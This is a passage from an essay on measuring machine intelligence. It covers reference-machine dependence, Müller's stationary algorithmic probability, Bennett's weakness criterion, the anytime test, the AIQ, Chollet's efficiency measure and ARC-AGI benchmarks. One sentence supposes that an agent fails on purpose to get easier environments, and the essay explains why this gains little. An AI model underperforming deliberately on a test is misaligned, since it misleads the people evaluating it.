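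The machines in these proofs are contrived, so a better defence is to exclude them. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change how agents compare. They suggested limiting the machine's complexity, for example by capping its number of states and symbols. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, and said the ranking of the simple agents they had considered wasn't particularly sensitive to it either.

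This is plausible when one agent is far more versatile than the other. On most machines we would think of using, a visitor who can learn any weekly timetable should beat one who has memorised a single timetable. But Legg and Hutter didn't prove a general result, and a difference of 8 bits was enough to reverse the order of P and Q. Two ordinary programming languages could easily differ by more than that.

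Another proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translating programs. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the standard machine. Judging by their figures, the rule also seems too lax. A machine with a dogmatic prior needs only ⌈−log₂ ε⌉ extra bits to imitate the original one, which is 4 bits when ε is 0.1. In the other direction, the translator has to describe π, ε and the original machine. If π is "do nothing", it takes very few bits to describe, so a limit generous enough to admit several ordinary programming languages would probably admit this machine too. The rule would exclude the machine that favours the hash circuit, because that circuit takes about 10,000 bits to describe.

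People could also agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a minimal machine as a "Schelling point", a choice people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. It counts background knowledge separately, including any interpreter for a researcher's favourite language. Everyone would then measure complexity on the same machine, and nobody could hide a preference for certain environments inside it. That is a good reason to adopt a standard, but it doesn't show that the standard machine ranks agents better than another minimal machine would.

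### Letting machines emulate one another

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to find neutral weights for the machines themselves. He started with a natural machine and a string of a million coin tosses. A second machine prints that string if its program is 0. If its program starts with 1, it runs the rest as the natural machine would. The probability of getting the string from a random program is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ on the natural machine, but over 1/2 on the second.

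The second machine seems unnatural, and Müller saw a way to make this precise. Perhaps unnatural machines are just those that are hard to imitate. The natural machine needs about a million bits to imitate the second machine, which needs only one extra bit to imitate the natural one.

After a universal machine reads the first bits of a program, it behaves like another machine running the remaining bits. If we feed it random bits, skipping any that would make it lose its universality, it turns into one machine after another. If it spent a fixed share of its time as each machine in the long run, we could use these shares to weight the machines.

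Suppose there were only two machines. At each step, the unnatural one turns into the natural one with probability 1/2, and the natural one turns into the unnatural one with probability 1/1,024. In the long run, the process would spend 512 times as long in the natural machine as in the unnatural one. We could then average over both machines, and the unnatural one would have little influence.

With all universal machines included, however, Müller proved that no such long-run shares exist. He constructed an endless series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Each machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. Starting from M₁, the probability of never returning to the ordinary machine is

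½ × ¾ × ⅞ × … ≈ 0.289.

The process can therefore drift through new machines forever, and the share of time that it spends as any particular machine falls to zero.

Müller's other argument applies more widely. Suppose we change every machine so that it prints the coin-toss market's record whenever it would have printed 7,000 ones, and vice versa. The changed machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so we can't tell from the pattern of imitation alone whether the simple string is the row of ones or the coin tosses. The class of all universal machines includes the machines produced by every relabelling of this kind that a program can carry out. If the class had neutral weights, each string would have the same probability as infinitely many others. The total can't exceed 1, so every string would have a probability of zero.

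Some smaller classes do have stable shares. Müller chooses a short string as a reset signal and considers machines that turn back into a particular machine U whenever the signal appears in their input. The process then keeps returning to U, so if the signal is 10 bits long, U gets a share of at least 1/1,024. Averaging over a suitable class can also remove some quirks of individual machines. If the class contains, for every machine, another that gives the same output with zeros and ones swapped, it no longer matters whether we record an open market as 1 or 0.

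But somebody has to choose U and the reset signal. Relabelling the outputs of any class with stable shares also gives another such class, and Müller concludes that this will be a problem for every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. We may still have practical reasons to prefer one way of recording a market, but his argument shows that these reasons can't come only from how well machines imitate one another.

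Averaging over machines doesn't help much either, because the assessor then has to choose weights for the machines instead of choosing one machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies a method that puts probabilities on universal machines as well as on programs. If every universal machine gets some probability, the method gives the same class of predictions as Solomonoff's original method with a single machine.

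### Bennett's objection to complexity

Michael Timothy Bennett (not Charles Bennett, who criticised program length in 1982) thinks the problem is relying on complexity at all. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) describes the world using a *vocabulary* of facts. A statement is a set of facts that can all be true together, and its complexity is the number of facts it lists. A statement listing "it is Wednesday" and "it is dry" has complexity 2, but if the vocabulary has a single fact for "it is a dry Wednesday", the same thing can be said with complexity 1. Bennett proves that if the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every statement has an equivalent of complexity 1. In that case, we can't use complexity to predict which statement will generalise best to new cases.

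The proof depends on counting each fact as one unit, however large the vocabulary is. Kolmogorov complexity counts bits instead, and picking one item out of a million takes about 20 bits if all are equally likely. No language can give every fact a short name. Bennett's result illustrates how the language determines which facts are simple, but it doesn't show that all programs are equally long.

Bennett suggests choosing the *weakest* policy that fits the data instead of the simplest. A policy's weakness is the number of statements in the language that contain everything it requires. For example, "go to the market on Wednesdays" is weaker than "go to the market on Wednesdays wearing a red coat". In his earlier experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing simple ones.

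Bennett also explains why simple theories often work well. He argues that weak rules generalise well, and that programmers and natural selection give such rules short forms because they are useful. Simplicity then goes along with success without causing it, just as people who travel by ambulance are more likely to die mainly because serious injuries lead to both the journeys and the deaths. If he is right, Occam's razor works partly because our languages already suit the world, which would make a badly chosen machine even less trustworthy.

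In a later survey, *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) writes that "complexity is a property of how a body interprets information". The same software can succeed or fail depending on the hardware that runs it and the world around it. He therefore defines intelligence as the adaptability of the whole system, including its body. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some others. On this view, Chen's man inside the powerful robot is part of a more adaptable system, even though his mind hasn't changed.

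This comparison doesn't need weights, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If one system can complete only the first of three tasks and another only the last two, neither can do everything the other can. Weakness gives a finer comparison between policies, but it depends on the vocabulary, which determines how many statements are consistent with a policy. Bennett's proof that weakness is the best guide also assumes that all tasks expressible in that vocabulary are equally likely. He regards this as impartial because nothing in the environment makes one goal preferable to another. But a different vocabulary gives a different list of tasks, so treating them all equally still depends on the choice of vocabulary.

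### Is the reference machine an assessor?

The reference machine is an assessor in the earlier sense, because it fixes the length of a thing's shortest description and so determines how much pattern the thing contains. But it only runs programs and doesn't have to recognise anything. It also gives weight to environments that no examiner understands.

Unlike an assessor in Goertzel's definition, a reference machine can't rule out a computable pattern entirely. An assessor that looks only for repeated stretches gives no credit for predicting a market that follows the digits of π. A badly chosen machine can make the credit extremely small, but not zero, because every universal machine has some program that produces those digits.

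Dependence on a reference machine makes the measure relative to the assessor, but it doesn't make the definition circular, since we can specify a machine without mentioning intelligence. As with C, the definition would become circular if we defined the right machine as the one on which intelligent agents score highest. The measure would also be circular in practice if researchers kept trying machines until people outscored chess programs, and then cited the scores as evidence that people are more intelligent.

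Even if the definition isn't circular, the reasons behind a reference machine's design can affect the scores. People design programming languages to keep programs for common tasks short, so a measure that uses Python as its reference machine gives more weight to environments that people find easy to describe.

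## What happens when a test has to fix its assessor?

A definition can leave the reference machine open, but anyone who wants scores from a test has to choose a machine or a set of problems, a limit on how long each system may try, and a rule for combining the results. Researchers have built some of these tests with simple programs as the assessor and others with people.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives three reasons why drawing environments at random according to their weights wouldn't be a good way to turn Legg and Hutter's measure into a test. The same trivial environments would keep coming up, since by the paper's rough estimate the 16 or so simplest ones have about 95% of the weight. Nobody can calculate the weights exactly, because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity (K), which is uncomputable. And some environments with short programs would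 take hours to respond to each action.

### Complexity that counts time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe deal with the last two problems by counting computing time. They start from a measure called Kt, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on time-limited complexity. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

Kt(x) = min { l(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x },

where t(p) is the number of steps that p takes to output x. A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps costs 120 bits, because 2²⁰ is about a million. A 115-bit program that does the same job in eight steps costs 118 bits, so it wins. Kosoy's second measure of goal-directedness makes the same trade between length and time.

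Unlike K, Kt is computable. Suppose a program that stores the record of a market has a Kt score of 7,100 bits. Any program still running after 2⁷¹⁰⁰ steps scores higher than that, so an assessor can stop it and move on. The calculation would eventually finish, though it would take absurdly long.

An environment responds repeatedly, so it has no single running time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore add the logarithm of the time its slowest response takes during the first n interactions. They need the limit n because some environments keep getting slower. For example, if an environment checks whether each turn's number is prime, the checks take longer as the numbers grow, so there is no slowest response.

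Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt in the late 1990s for the *C-test*, in which examinees give the next letter in a series. The series a, d, g, j has a Kt of 9, and the answer is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a Kt of 12. It alternates between a sequence that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every other letter, so the answer is g. The test uses only series where no rival pattern of similar complexity fits the letters. This reduces the problem with 2, 4, 6, 8, where a clever examinee can defend 58 as the next number, and makes the choice of machine matter less.

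People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But Sanghi and Dowe showed in 2003 that a fairly simple program could do reasonably well on typical IQ questions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as evidence that completing series was only part of intelligence, and wanted a test in which the examinee acts.

### Choosing fair environments

Many environments, such as a town where every lunch is equally good, don't reveal differences between agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe allow only *reward-sensitive* environments, where an agent can affect its total reward within the next n actions, whatever it has done so far.

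This rules out the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's proofs, where an agent never gets any reward again, but not a near-hell where the agent gets −1 for one action and −0.999 for another. A footnote in the 2010 paper mentions setting a minimum difference between rewards, which would exclude the near-hell too, but somebody would have to choose the minimum.

The rule also excludes some familiar games, such as draughts, where a player can reach positions from which every move loses. Scoring a loss in 45 moves above a loss in 25 would fix this, but an agent that plays the rescored game well may be pursuing a slightly different goal. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe don't go as far as requiring that an agent can always undo its mistakes. They think that would make the test too easy, since mistakes in real environments are often permanent.

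Environments also have to be *balanced*. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must average 0 in the long run. In the town with the Wednesday and Saturday market, someone who tosses a coin each day to choose between the market and the café averages about 3.5 points. A tester could subtract 3.5 from each day's score, so that the woman who always goes to the café would average 1.5 and the woman who knows the timetable would average 2.1. The tester could then shrink the scores to fit between −1 and 1.

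That zero point depends on how the test lists the actions. If the café has two doors and the test counts them as separate actions, a random visitor eats there on two days out of three and averages 4.0. Everybody's score then falls by half a point, even though the town hasn't changed.

### A test that can stop at any time

The test has to suit a chimpanzee, a professor and a program that makes a million decisions a second, without the examiner knowing beforehand which is taking it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose an *anytime test*, which gives a rough score if it stops early and a more accurate one if it continues.

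The agent starts in an environment of complexity 1 and has one microsecond. After each environment, the time limit grows by half, and the complexity level rises or falls by a fraction equal to half the agent's average reward. An agent at level 8 that averages 0.5 moves up to level 10, while one that averages −0.5 moves down to level 6. No agent gets the same environment twice. The final score is the agent's average reward over all the environments it has tried.

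An agent might try to cheat by failing on purpose so that it gets easy environments again. But the difficulty falls only as far as the agent's rewards do, so the agent loses about as much by failing as it can gain from the easier environments.

The level doesn't enter the score directly, but the rewards determine the level, so the two are linked. If each reward is small, the total is roughly twice the natural logarithm of the level reached. An agent that climbs from level 1 to level 20 collects about 6.0 in total, and one that reaches level 40 collects about 7.4. (This ignores the times when the test raises the level because it has run out of unused environments.)

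The adaptive levels are meant to avoid the dispute over whether simple or complex environments should count for more. Each agent spends most of the test near the limit of its ability. But an agent that is bad at simple environments and good at complex ones can get stuck near the lowest level until it has used up the environments there.

Speed strongly affects scores in this version. A twenty-minute test has room for about 50 environments, and the first 35 last less than a second each. Someone who needs a second to react scores 0 in all of those. If she then averages 0.6 in the remaining 15, her final score is 0.18, whereas a program that averages 0.6 from the start scores 0.6. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that slow agents get many zeros at first, and offer a second version that counts interactions instead of seconds. An examiner could use both versions to find out whether a low-scoring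 agent lacks intelligence or is just slow.

The algorithm also needs a class of environments to draw from. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe five, which range from a row of cups that change colour to board games written in a standard language for describing rules. In one of them, an agent moves around a grid of 81 cells with two objects called Good and Evil. Its reward at each step is

r = 1/(distance to Good + 1) − 1/(distance to Evil + 1).

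An agent that learns how Good moves can stay with it and earn a reward close to 1. In the most general class, any computable rule can determine the layout and how objects move, so this class comes closest to Legg and Hutter's idea.

A program selects the environments, measures their complexity and changes the level, so the test doesn't need an intelligent examiner. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe contrast this with the Turing test, in which a human judge adapts the questions. They admit that a biased choice of universal machine can still favour some abilities over others.

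They also concede that a random program will almost never produce an environment with other intelligent beings in it, though much of human intelligence may have evolved for dealing with other people. They suggest testing agents alone first, then putting agents with similar scores into the same environments. The second test uses intelligence scores to measure intelligence, but the first doesn't, so the procedure has a starting point that isn't circular.

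### People against a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to 20 students and staff from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. Q-learning keeps a table of the reward expected from each action in each situation and updates it after every step.

Each test had seven exercises, in spaces with three to nine cells. Good and Evil repeated a fixed sequence of moves and left positive or negative rewards in the cells they visited. The players could see every cell, but nobody told them which object was which. The researchers used neutral symbols, rather than a skull and crossbones for Evil, for instance, to avoid giving people unfair hints.

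People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.51) and didn't vary significantly with the number of cells. With only 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good. But the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 in favour of people to about 0.09 in favour of Q-learning, so a large human advantage on these exercises is unlikely.

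Insa-Cabrera and colleagues didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the tests were probably not general enough. They had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings in 1,000 sessions each and keeping the best. Good and Evil never reacted to anything, and the test neither adapted to the player nor used the most general class of environments. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this simplified version than against the full anytime test.

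Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suspected that the environments had a simple random structure, which suits algorithms better than people. That seems plausible, because almost nothing people know about objects, stories and other people helps them predict a repeated string of moves.

The researchers also needed an assessor to measure the complexity of each exercise. They compressed the sequence of moves with a compressor from the same family as gzip, and used the compressed length as the measure. The table shows how this length correlated with the players' rewards. A negative number means that players tended to do worse when the moves were harder to compress.

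| Cells | Steps allowed | Correlation for people | Correlation for Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | −0.47 | −0.61 |
| 4 | 30 | −0.13 | −0.54 |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.53 |
| 6 | 50 | −0.52 | −0.40 |
| 7 | 60 | −0.28 | −0.44 |
| 8 | 70 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| 9 | 80 | −0.15 | −0.47 |

Over all the exercises, the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning, both statistically significant. So an assessor with no intelligence could partly predict which problems would be hard. Its predictions were better for Q-learning, where complexity accounted for about 20% of the variation in rewards, than for people, where it accounted for about 7%. One possible reason is that people remember earlier exercises, whereas the researchers could reset Q-learning each time.

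Insa Cabrera's 2011 master's thesis, *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, says that one aim was to check whether the measured difference between people and algorithms matched the expected difference. When it didn't, the researchers blamed the test. This is a reasonable way to develop a measure, much as one would distrust a new thermometer that showed ice to be warmer than steam. But if they had adjusted the environments until people scored higher, it would have been circular to use the result as new evidence that people are more intelligent.

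Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wanted new distributions that favour environments "where intelligence can show its full potential". Taken literally, that would bring the circularity back, because one would have to recognise intelligence before choosing the environments. But they also named features that one can describe without mentioning intelligence, such as reacting to the agent or rewarding it for building on what it learned earlier.

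### Sampling environments by writing random programs

Legg and Veness, one of whom had helped to devise universal intelligence, stayed closer to the original formula. Their test, the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient* or AIQ, doesn't measure the complexity of any environment. Instead, a computer writes programs at random and runs each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments automatically get more weight. If an agent earns V₁, V₂ and so on in N such environments, its estimated score is

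Υ̂(π) = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_N) / N.

This takes far less computation. To find the complexity of a series produced by a 15-symbol program, the C-test's designers had to run over two trillion programs. Legg and Veness only have to run the programs they draw, but they never know how complex an environment really is, because a shorter program might produce the same one.

They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine. Almost any string of symbols is a valid program, so it is easy to generate programs at random. They added an instruction that produces random symbols, so that environments could involve chance. A program gets 1,000 steps to respond to each action, and about 90% of programs stay within that limit. The computer discards the rest, along with any program that lacks an instruction to read the agent's actions or one to produce output.

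The first bit of each program determines whether the computer reverses the rewards. An environment and its reward-reversed version are equally likely, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 overall. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted each environment to be balanced on its own, whereas here the balance holds only across pairs.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
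|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Basic Q-learning |
| Q(λ) | A more general form of Q-learning |
| HLQ(λ) | Similar to Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by building a model of the environment and simulating possible futures |

After 100,000 interactions in each environment, the scores rose in this order, as Legg and Veness had expected. Part of the order was more or less guaranteed, though. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and they searched for the best settings for each agent, so Q(λ) could hardly do worse than Q(0) except through sampling error.

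The ranking also depended on how many interactions the agents had to learn from. With fewer, MC-AIXI lost its lead because its complicated model took longer to learn, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Legg and Hutter's formula includes some environments that reward patience and others that reward haste. Legg and Veness instead used a fixed number of interactions and counted every reward equally, so the examiner's choice of that number can decide which agent ranks first.

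They tried several small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 memory symbols instead of 5, or swapping the order in which it outputs observations and rewards. The results were qualitatively the same. But they used only one language, BF, and they say this gives just one data point. They were encouraged that it was the first machine they tried, since that means they hadn't searched for one that gave sensible results.

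A different language could still change the scores. Legg and Veness note that a machine resembling the language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour those that are easy to describe with logical rules. A much more complex machine could simulate three-dimensional space and elementary physics. That would make the test more relevant to the real world, but someone would have to decide which parts of the world to build in. Hibbard had made the same kind of trade-off when he proposed a numerical programming language.

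*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) reports an attempt to reproduce the results. The scores of Freq and the three versions of Q-learning matched the originals well, but MC-AIXI's differed. The three experiments used the default settings, different numbers of actions and different numbers of observations. They are therefore better evidence of whether the software gives stable results than of whether another language would give the same ranking. A later conference paper, *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, extends the approach to policy-optimisation agents, which directly adjust their rule for choosing actions.

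The AIQ isn't circular, because the computer that runs it doesn't recognise any patterns and the examiners don't need to either. When Legg and Veness looked at environments with programs of about 30 symbols, many seemed incomprehensible to them, but an agent that earned rewards there would still have got credit.

That freedom from human judgement makes it harder to say what the scores are useful for. Random programs produce few environments like those people care about, and a game like chess would practically never appear. Legg and Veness wanted a simple, natural machine, and the one they used produces problems that resemble the abstract puzzles in some IQ tests.

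### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer and AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone. He argued that enough built-in knowledge or training data can give a system almost any level of skill at a given task. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, relative to a stated range of tasks.

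His formula takes each task in that range and divides the difficulty of generalising by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and its experience. One then averages over possible courses of training, multiplies by the value placed on the skill, and averages over the tasks. The three quantities in the fraction are all shares of the shortest program that performs the task well enough:

- The *generalisation difficulty* is the share that is still missing once one has the shortest program that does best on the training examples.
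- *Prior knowledge* is the share that the system already contains before training.
- *Experience* is the share that the training data offers to the system, added up over the whole of its training.

Suppose two visitors want to learn when a town's market opens. For both, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and prior knowledge is 0.2. The first learns the timetable as soon as she has seen enough evidence, so her experience is 0.2 and she scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second has to see the same evidence five times before he learns it, so his experience is 1.0 and he scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, even though both eat equally well once they know the timetable.

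On this measure, the circuit that outputs a slow hash gets no credit for its skill, because it contains the whole solution from the start and has nothing left to generalise.

The lengths of these programs measure algorithmic complexity, so they depend on the choice of reference machine. Bennett argues that Chollet's definition descends from Legg and Hutter's and is highly subjective for the same reason, since both treat intelligence as a property of software that acts on the world through an interpreter.

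Small differences between machines affect Chollet's formula less than Legg and Hutter's. Eight extra bits of program length divide an environment's weight by 256 in Legg and Hutter's formula, but change the share of a 200-bit solution by about four percentage points in Chollet's. But a machine with the right built-in command might shorten a solution from 200 bits to 20, which could change every term in Chollet's fraction. Nobody can calculate the exact scores on either machine, because the shortest programs are uncomputable.

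Chollet's definition isn't circular either, since one can specify the tasks, the system's starting state and its training data without mentioning intelligence. Another advantage is that the examiner has to state the range of tasks. The definition doesn't provide a single score for every purpose, because a system may learn efficiently in one range of tasks and slowly in another.

### People as the assessor

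Instead of trying to calculate his formula for real systems, Chollet published a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to keep only the largest shape.

The puzzles are supposed to require only basic knowledge that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as that objects persist and don't merge when they touch. They also use counting, simple geometry and the idea that things can have goals. Chollet chose this knowledge to make the comparison fair. If everybody starts with roughly the same relevant knowledge, it matters less that the score doesn't adjust for it.

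People act as the assessor here because they design the rules and because their ability to solve the puzzles shows that the examples contain enough information. A few pairs of grids always fit many rules. In the C-test, the choice between such rules depended on their complexity on a particular machine, whereas ARC relies on people's tendency to find the same rule natural.

This test comes closer to being circular than the others do. If the designers defined a good puzzle as one that intelligent beings can solve, nobody could apply the definition without first deciding who is intelligent. The designers can avoid this by choosing particular volunteers and accepting the puzzles those volunteers solve, regardless of how intelligent anyone thinks they are.

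When a test has to fix its assessor, that limits what one may conclude from the scores. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports that people can solve 100% of the environments in the latest version. The foundation tried out the environments on people while designing them, so this figure partly reflects how they were selected and can't serve as independent evidence that people are intelligent. Low scores for machines also need careful interpretation, because the foundation has deliberately looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

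ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small interactive games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to explore, and its score falls as it needs more actions compared with people. This brings the test closer to Chollet's formula, but the test still counts only experience within the game. A language model may have seen trillions of words and many similar games before the test begins, and none of that lowers its score.

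Frontier models scored below 1% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Later models may do much better.

### Where does the system end?

A model's score also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes observations to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. Suppose a model scores 40% with a plain harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 70% with one that the model's developer designed to help it keep track of the game. The model is the same in both cases, so the extra 30 points come from the harness and don't show progress over time.

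Which score to use depends on what we want to know. The woman who keeps the market timetable in a diary does better if we count the diary as part of her, and a harness that manages a model's memory raises the same question about where the system ends. Someone comparing models should use the score from the plain harness, but the other score might be better for judging what customers could do with the whole product, provided customers can get the same harness.

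Under Chollet's formula, any knowledge in a harness that helps with these games in particular belongs with the system's priors and should lower its score. But a harness that only helps the model keep track of what has happened may be useful for many other tasks too. The percentages can't distinguish between these cases, because the test doesn't measure prior knowledge.

A system that earns full marks has matched people on games that people can solve and that use only the kinds of pattern people find natural. It gets no credit for finding regularities that no human tester could find, and the test can't rank two systems that both get nearly everything right.

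In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues try to remove this limit with a "human-agnostic" test for frontier models. They use open-ended problems of increasing complexity, based on algorithmic information theory rather than on the answers people expect. Such a test can keep getting harder after people can no longer solve the problems, but the method its designers choose for estimating complexity then becomes the assessor.
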